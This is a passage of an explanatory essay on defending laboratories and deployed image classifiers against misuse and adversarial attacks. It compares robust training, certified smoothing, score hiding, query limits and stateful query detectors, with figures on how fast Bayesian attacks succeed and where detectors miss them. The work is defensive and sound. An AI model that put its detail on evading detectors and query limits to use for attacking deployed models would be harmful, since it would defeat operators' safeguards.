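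Testing also needs a laboratory, although automation has made some kinds of test much faster. *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting*, a review of work on hydrogen production, lists automated laboratories that run roughly 50 to 200 experiments a day. One of them, at the University of Liverpool, uses Bayesian optimisation and runs about 100 a day. At that rate, 7,750 tests would take 78 days instead of ten years. These laboratories use equipment built to measure specific properties, such as catalyst performance, so not every property can be tested this quickly.

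On this evidence, the main constraint is the means to make and test candidates. A reliable objective is also scarce, largely because it depends on those means. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests needed, so it would not help someone who cannot run any. It would add most to a well-equipped programme, probably a state's, or to someone who could hire an automated laboratory.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

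In a self-driving laboratory, the optimisation loop controls automated equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists Bayesian optimisation among the methods commonly used to choose the experiments. A cloud laboratory is a commercial facility where customers specify experiments through a web interface and robots carry them out. The two overlap, and Tobias and Wahab (2025) write in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* that reports of AI-directed experiments in cloud laboratories have begun to appear.

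The roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues that dual-use risk is concentrated where capable AI agents are used with automated laboratories, because automation lowers the barrier for both legitimate and malicious users. It adds that current biosecurity policy does not address this risk.

The concern about cloud laboratories is reasonable, but the present capacity for misuse looks limited. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, conclude that a cloud laboratory could help a weapons programme only with development and testing. Scaling up production and turning a substance into a weapon would remain major hurdles. Customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment and foresee where it might fail, and some techniques have no robotic version yet. The industry is also small, and OPCW cites a count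 of 15 cloud laboratory organisations. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* warns that exaggerating the danger could alienate allies biosecurity specialists need.

Most published safeguards for self-driving laboratories are designed to prevent accidents. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes putting a layer of fixed rules between the AI planner and the machines, since tests of current models show serious gaps in their knowledge of laboratory safety. The operator first writes down limits on the state of the equipment, such as maximum temperatures and pressures. A controller then changes each command as little as necessary to stay within them. For a heater with a maximum temperature M and a current temperature T, one version of the rule is

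rate of heating ≤ γ (M − T)

where γ is a positive constant. Take a maximum of 80°C and a γ of 0.1 per minute. At 70°C the heater may warm by at most 1°C a minute, and at 79°C by at most 0.1°C. If the planner asks for 3°C a minute at 70°C, the controller allows 1. Before any physical step, the system also simulates the operation and checks the result against the limits, and it keeps a record of everything it does.

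Safety limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure protect people and equipment from a planner's mistakes. They do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because making a harmful substance may not require unsafe conditions, and an operator with bad intentions can change the limits. *Safe-SDL* mentions misuse only briefly.

The same position in the loop is still a good place to check for misuse. A filter can't detect misuse from an optimiser's numbers, but a laboratory has to translate them into named materials and steps before acting on them. A provider can screen that recipe regardless of which algorithm chose it. The records also let an investigator reconstruct what a customer ordered. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) builds on this approach with detailed event logs, and states that institutional approval and on-site training are still necessary in addition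 to the software.

### Controls on materials, software and laboratory access

Export licensing already covers many of the physical ingredients. The Australia Group, an informal body of 43 participants including the EU and all its member states, agrees common lists of chemicals, organisms, equipment and related technology. The EU applies these lists through its dual-use regulation. An unlisted item also needs a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that it may be intended for a chemical or biological weapons programme.

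Brockmann and colleagues examined how these rules apply to a cloud laboratory in another country. A customer may need a licence to send it a listed material, and the laboratory may need one to ship a product back. Data are harder to classify. The result of an optimisation, such as an improved molecular structure, will usually count as early-stage research and could fall under the exemption for basic science.

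The argument for controlling materials and equipment is that they are scarce and that most people who run optimisers never order anything on the control lists. The main weakness is that the lists name substances in advance, and a search may produce an unlisted one. The rule on unlisted items applies only if somebody already has grounds for suspicion. The OPCW also warns that if design software feeds a remote laboratory, the user may never buy chemicals or equipment, so purchase records show only part of the activity.

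Controls on design and synthesis-planning software would act earlier. The OPCW found that some vendors offer these tools with little or no check on who uses them. It suggested verifying users' identity and purpose, blocking requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Urbina's group proposed restricting access to its own software and setting up a hotline for reporting suspected misuse.

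Von Csefalvay opposed new regulation of this kind, arguing that nobody had shown the threat was real, that the tools had been available for years, and that restrictions would hamper the benign majority without stopping a determined adversary. This is a strong objection to licensing general-purpose software, especially since anyone can run open-source tools on their own computer, where a vendor's filter doesn't apply. It is weaker against an identity check on a hosted service, which takes honest users a few minutes. Testing models for dangerous abilities also has a drawback, because, as BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity* points out, a published benchmark could show malicious users which models would help them most.

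Laboratory access is probably the best place for additional controls, because a provider can see both the customer and the complete experiment. Providers generally ask for personal details, an affiliation and payment information. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that the limited screening now in place would deter a motivated customer who could hide their identity and intentions. The Biden-era US framework for screening orders of genetic material officially defines a cloud laboratory, but that definition alone doesn't require anyone to check what customers ask for.

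Laboratories also receive few enough jobs for people to review the doubtful ones. If a hypothetical provider ran 10,000 jobs a year and its screen wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 100 false alarms to review, or about two a week. A design website with 10 million requests a year and the same error rate would have 100,000 false alarms.

Reviews would still delay some legitimate research, and customers may not want a provider's staff to examine confidential projects. An affiliation doesn't prove good intentions, since a covert state programme could order through a genuine university. The OPCW wants to develop a list of warning signs with its member states, which would give reviewers more information than a name and an institution. None of these checks would apply to a state that runs its own automated laboratory, so outside governments would have to rely mainly on controlling the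 laboratory's supply of materials and equipment.

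## Defending a deployed model

The operator of an image classifier often can't tell an attack from an ordinary picture, whereas a laboratory can read an order before filling it. The operator can still make the model harder to fool, or make it harder to search for inputs that fool it. Robustness comes first, because obstacles to searching don't stop a transferred attack, which needs only one query.

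### Robust training

Robust training, usually called adversarial training, makes attacks part of the training process. For each batch of images, the developer looks for the perturbations that do the most damage to the current network, then adjusts the weights so that it labels the perturbed images correctly. Let L(w; x, y) be the error of a network with weights w on an image x with label y. Ordinary training lowers the average of L(w; x, y) over the training images. Robust training lowers the average of

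max L(w; x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In adversarial training, the developer solves the same maximisation problem as the attacker, but has the model's gradients and so doesn't need a surrogate. If the developer takes ten gradient steps to find each perturbation, training still needs about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

Robust training leaves fewer adversarial examples within the bound, so any search is less likely to find one. Cheng and colleagues attacked three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same bound and budget as in their main tests. On ordinary networks, P-BO had succeeded every time and Square Attack about 94% of the time. The table shows how much worse the attacks did on the robustly trained networks. Its average query counts include only successful attacks.

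| Robust network | P-BO: success | Average queries | Plain Bayesian: success | Average queries | Square Attack: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 33.9% | 31 | 23.7% | 354 | 15.0% | 319 |
| From 2020 | 36.2% | 27 | 26.1% | 232 | 13.2% | 340 |
| From 2021 | 27.2% | 22 | 20.4% | 180 | 11.6% | 269 |

P-BO used a robustly trained substitute model in these tests because an ordinary one is of little use against such targets. If each failed attack is counted as using the full budget of 1,000 queries, P-BO needed about 1,800 to 2,700 queries per success, compared with fewer than 20 on ordinary networks.

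P-BO still needed a median of only 11 queries on each of the three networks for the images that remained vulnerable. An attacker who gave up after 11 queries would therefore succeed on at least 13.6% of images against the 2021 network, using at most about 81 queries per success. This means robust training protects much better against an attacker who must alter one particular image than against one who can pick any image that works.

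More recent networks are more robust, though they still lose accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robustly trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust network in each category.

| Images and bound | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, no attack |
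|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Some of the gap in accuracy comes from architecture, since the best ordinary classifiers use different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity bound and 8.5 on ImageNet.

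Whether the loss of accuracy on normal images is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 99.5% of normal images and wrong on every attacked one, while the robust classifier in the first row is right on 93.6% of normal images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. The robust classifier might therefore be worth using at a border checkpoint, but there is no reason to use it for a photo album.

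Robust training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 robust networks under several norms. The CIFAR-10 network with the best overall record under the l-infinity norm labelled 67% of images correctly at an l-infinity bound of 8/255, 63% at an l2 bound of 0.5, and only 8% at an l1 bound of 12. An attacker who can choose the norm will look for the one under which the network is least accurate. Some attacks, such as painting lines on a road, don't stay within any of these bounds.

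### Certified smoothing

A better search might still succeed where the attacks in a test failed. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in them, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives that label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

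R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, credit the result to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The formula works because shifting the input by a small amount moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. After a shift of length r, the probability of the winning label is still at least

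Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of p = 0.9, shifting the input by 0.3 leaves that probability at 0.75 or more. The lower limit falls to one half at a shift of 0.64, which is the certified radius R.

The guarantee holds against every optimiser because it covers every perturbation within the radius. A Bayesian search confined to that region would use up its query budget without finding an adversarial example, however good its surrogate or substitute model.

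The certified radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the l2 bounds of 5, 10 and 20 that Shukla and colleagues used in their hard-label attacks on ImageNet, so it does not rule out attacks at any of those bounds.

Extra noise can't easily close the gap. The operator has to estimate p from a sample, and even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Certifying a radius of 5 would require σ to be at least 1.56, and a radius of 20 would require at least 6.25. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide the picture. Keeping σ at 1 and taking more samples doesn't help much, since a radius of 5 would then require about 24 million copies, all with the same label.

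Accuracy also falls as the radius grows. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of ImageNet images that the system both labels correctly and certifies to the stated radius. Sun and colleagues' method uses a second network to choose the noise level for each image, while the methods in the other two rows use a fixed level. All three methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images.

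| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Choosing the noise level separately for each image avoided the collapse at a radius of 2, but the fixed level of 0.5 did slightly better at every smaller radius.

A guarantee can be compared with a test result on CIFAR-10. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 1.74, so a certificate with a radius of 1.75 covers every perturbation allowed under an l-infinity bound of 8/255. Sun and colleagues' method certified 8.8% of images at 1.75, whereas the best robustly trained network resisted AutoAttack on 75.3%. The certificate is a harder standard to meet because it also covers many perturbations that the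 l-infinity bound forbids. Even so, an operator who wants a proof has to accept that it will cover far fewer images.

Smoothing takes a lot of computing. Even without a certificate, a smoothed answer typically needs about 100 runs of the classifier. Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds to certify an input by the standard method and 23 seconds by their own, using 10,000 noisy copies on one graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network, so the certificates depend on the accuracy of that approximation.

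### Hiding the scores or adding noise

A service can return just the predicted label, without confidence scores. A Bayesian search then gets no sign of progress until it succeeds, and P-BO no longer works in its published form.

Hiding confidence scores is easy, but it does not stop hard-label attacks such as the one by Shukla and colleagues. It also withholds information that honest customers may need. For example, a hospital that wants a person to check every uncertain diagnosis needs to know how confident the model was.

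Rounding the scores is a compromise that hides only an attacker's early progress. At the start of a targeted attack, the target class's score may rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, which is a large improvement under the logarithmic objective of Ru and colleagues. Rounded to two decimal places, both scores are 0.00, so the attacker cannot detect the improvement. Once the score is large enough not to round to zero, the search can follow it as it would without rounding.

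Another option is to add random noise to the scores. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021), this was effective when attackers had realistic limits on the cost of queries. Noise disrupts attacks most when they estimate a slope from two very similar inputs, because dividing by the small distance between them magnifies the error. If two queries are 0.01 apart and each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the error in the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is larger than a true slope of 0.1.

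A Bayesian search copes better because its surrogate already has a term for noise and can combine many imprecise answers. If the noise has standard deviation s and the attacker repeats a query n times, the average has an error of

s / √n

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging 36 repeats of a query reduces the standard error to 0.05. The operator can make exact repeats useless by always returning the same noisy answer for the same input, but this only reduces the attacker's benefit from averaging, because the surrogate also averages over nearby inputs.

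The averaging still uses up queries. The attacker needs 72 queries per candidate to distinguish two candidates whose true values differ by 0.1, if the difference must be twice its standard error. Doubling the noise raises that to 288. Noise can therefore turn an attack that needs few queries into one that needs many, especially near the start, when all the candidates look similar.

If the operator adds too much noise to the scores, the model will give wrong answers. For example, if the two highest scores are 0.6 and 0.4 and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their order reverses about 8% of the time. The operator could choose the label before adding the noise, so that the noise never changes the label, but this wouldn't hinder a hard-label attack, which ignores scores.

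Input noise can also affect hard-label attacks, because an altered image near the decision boundary may get different labels on different attempts. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds noise to every query because an operator can't easily tell hostile queries from normal ones. The noise has to stay small to preserve the predictions for honest users. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) tested a similar defence against eight query-based attacks and found that it worked with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. The defence needs one extra line of code, so it is worth trying even if a patient attacker can average out some of the noise.

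### Limits on queries

Limiting queries per account works well against large-scale attacks but badly against a single attack. If a service allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, the hard-label Bayesian attack on ResNet-50, which takes 528 queries per success, would produce about two successful images a day. P-BO would produce more than 50 a day against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Someone who needs one altered photograph could therefore finish within a day without exceeding the limit. A spammer who wants 10,000 altered images at 528 queries each would need 5.3 million queries, which would take one account more than 14 years.

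A query limit would have to be as low as a few dozen queries to stop a single attack, which is too low for legitimate customers such as a shop that wants labels for 500 product photographs. Requiring identity checks and payment details makes it harder to get extra accounts and lets the operator keep a higher limit.

Tight query limits also favour attackers who use Bayesian optimisation. Suppose the service could limit attackers to 100 queries per image. Against ResNet-50, Sign-OPT would rarely succeed within that limit and RayS would fail on at least half of the images, but the Bayesian attack would still fool the model on at least 36%. A strict limit blocks the simpler methods first, so a better optimiser adds the most marginal risk when a service is well defended.

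### Detecting runs of similar queries

Limiting queries per image is more useful than limiting them per account, but the operator first has to recognise that many slightly different files are versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed doing this by looking at sequences of queries. Every query in a small-perturbation attack is the same photograph plus a change of at most ε, so under an l-infinity bound no two queries can differ by more than 2ε at any pixel. An ordinary customer's pictures usually have little in common.

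*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design of a stateful defense. A feature extractor turns each query into a compact description, and a detector compares it with stored descriptions of earlier queries. If the similarity to any of them passes a threshold, the operator can reject the query or ban the account. The paper reports that Blacklight, a well-known detector of this kind, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

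The main drawback is false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that some harmless queries are also very similar to each other. A security camera, for example, may submit thousands of nearly identical frames.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second stage to distinguish attacks from camera frames. The first stage collects runs of similar images. Once a run contains at least 15 queries, the second stage uses a standard statistical test to check whether the classifier's scores depend on the scores before them. Scores in an attack tend to do so because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, while scores for camera frames should vary more independently. The operator can apply the test even if customers never see the scores.

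The table shows results averaged over five attacks. Each test stream contained the first 50 queries of an attack and 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 camera frames.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries detected | CIFAR-10: false-alarm rate | ImageNet: attack queries detected | ImageNet: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
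| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The false-alarm rate is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues define it in two ways. If 6% is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, a stream of 7,000 produces 420 false alarms. If it is the share of flagged queries that are harmless, the same stream produces about three. In a second experiment with clearer results, the researchers used 300 harmless runs of 50 queries for each data set. The runs contained random photographs, noisy copies of one image, or camera frames. The two-stage detector flagged none of them and caught all 100 attacks. Blacklight at its recommended settings flagged 197 of the harmless runs on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet.

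Even a low false-alarm rate matters on a large service. At the threshold Lee and colleagues chose, their statistical test wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sequences. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 harmless sequences of similar images a day would get 2,000 false alarms, too many for automatic bans. Computing is a smaller concern, since the detector processed about 30,000 ImageNet queries without a graphics processor at around 5 milliseconds per query. The detector also has to keep records derived from customers' images, which some customers may not accept.

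The two-stage detector's main weakness against Bayesian attacks is its speed. It needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Successful P-BO attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks averaged 14 to 19 queries, and successful hard-label Bayesian attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 46. Many of these attacks would therefore succeed before the detector identified them. The operator could still ban the account and investigate, but the attacker would already have the altered image. None of the five attacks in the detector's experiment was Bayesian, so it is unclear how well the second stage would recognise one.

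Attackers who adapt to this kind of detector have weakened several published versions. Detection is therefore best combined with robust training, which makes most searches long enough for the detector to have a chance of catching them. On the 2021 robust network, successful attacks using plain Bayesian optimisation needed 180 queries on average, about nine times as many as the two-stage detector needed to flag an attack on CIFAR-10.

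### Testing with several attacks

An operator needs to know how robust a model is before choosing among these defences, and testing it with a single attack can be misleading. If the attack fails on an image, the operator cannot tell from that result whether the image is safe or the attack was too weak.

Different attacks fail on different images, so combining them gives a better estimate of a classifier's robustness. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on three images with perturbations of size 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, while attack B needs 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. At a bound of 0.45, each attack alone leaves two of the three images apparently safe. Taking the smaller perturbation for each image gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so only one image still appears safe.

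Even a strong attack can miss images on which another attack succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared two attacks that change only a few pixels. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack fooled the target model on 455 images where the older one failed, but the older one succeeded on 263 where the new one failed. A developer who used only the stronger new attack would have missed those 263.

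Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing among several attacks, each of which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per extra query. They built the combinations of attacks on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The attacks are white-box, and the researchers count each forward or backward pass through the network as a query, so these figures are not comparable with the query limits of black-box attacks.

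The result is a curve showing how accuracy falls as the bound grows, whereas AutoAttack tests one bound at a time. With 12,000 queries, the new combinations' curves came at least as close as AutoAttack's to the worst case found by the whole pool on 10 of the 13 test networks under the l-infinity norm, 12 under l2 and all 13 under l1. But at AutoAttack's standard l-infinity bound, the new combinations were at least as strong on only 5 of the 13, though the average difference was just 0.2 percentage points. AutoAttack is still a good choice for that common test.

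The whole curve matters because the ranking of defences changes along it. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 bound, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. A company that chose a network by its result at one bound could end up with a worse defence against the attacks it faces.

A curve of estimated robustness against the number of queries can also save testing time. The estimate can only fall as testing continues, because further queries may find smaller successful perturbations. If a new network already appears less robust after 4,000 queries per image than the current one did after 12,000, the developer can reject it without further tests.

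The pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients. Some defences make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, so a model with such a defence could pass these tests and still be vulnerable to a black-box attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness testing, checks for this by comparing white-box and black-box results. It also tests each model under several norms.

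Defenders can also use Bayesian optimisation to test models for weaknesses. A developer can add a Bayesian attack to the set of attacks used in testing, as a check on the gradient attacks. A customer of a closed model can use one because it doesn't need access to the model's gradients. The method is useful even to the model's owner when each test is slow, as in a driving simulator, or when the tester wants to find many different failures, as in the red teaming of chatbots.

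### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. Robust training and query monitoring both fit this wording, and providers can choose which to use.

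These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain kinds of biometric identification and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

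Article 15 does not cover many of the targets in the attack literature. An ordinary spam filter or photo-tagging service is not high-risk under the Act, and cars come under separate vehicle-approval law. A different article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing.

Article 15 sets no norm, perturbation bound, query budget or maximum attack success rate. The Act leaves such details largely to technical standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Fixed numbers in the law would have dated quickly, and a single bound would make little sense for both a face recogniser and a recruitment tool.

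NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives developers and regulators common terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and describes the known defences and their limits. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples that have held up. Formal verification proves mathematically that no perturbation within a bound can change a particular network's answer. Sun and colleagues note that such exact methods scale poorly to large models, which is why smoothing is the more common way to get a guarantee.

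The Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness the provider tested it for. That statement will be informative only if it describes the test in the taxonomy's terms and names the attacks. Otherwise, a provider that tried only one weak method for 100 queries could truthfully say that its classifier resisted 95% of attacks.
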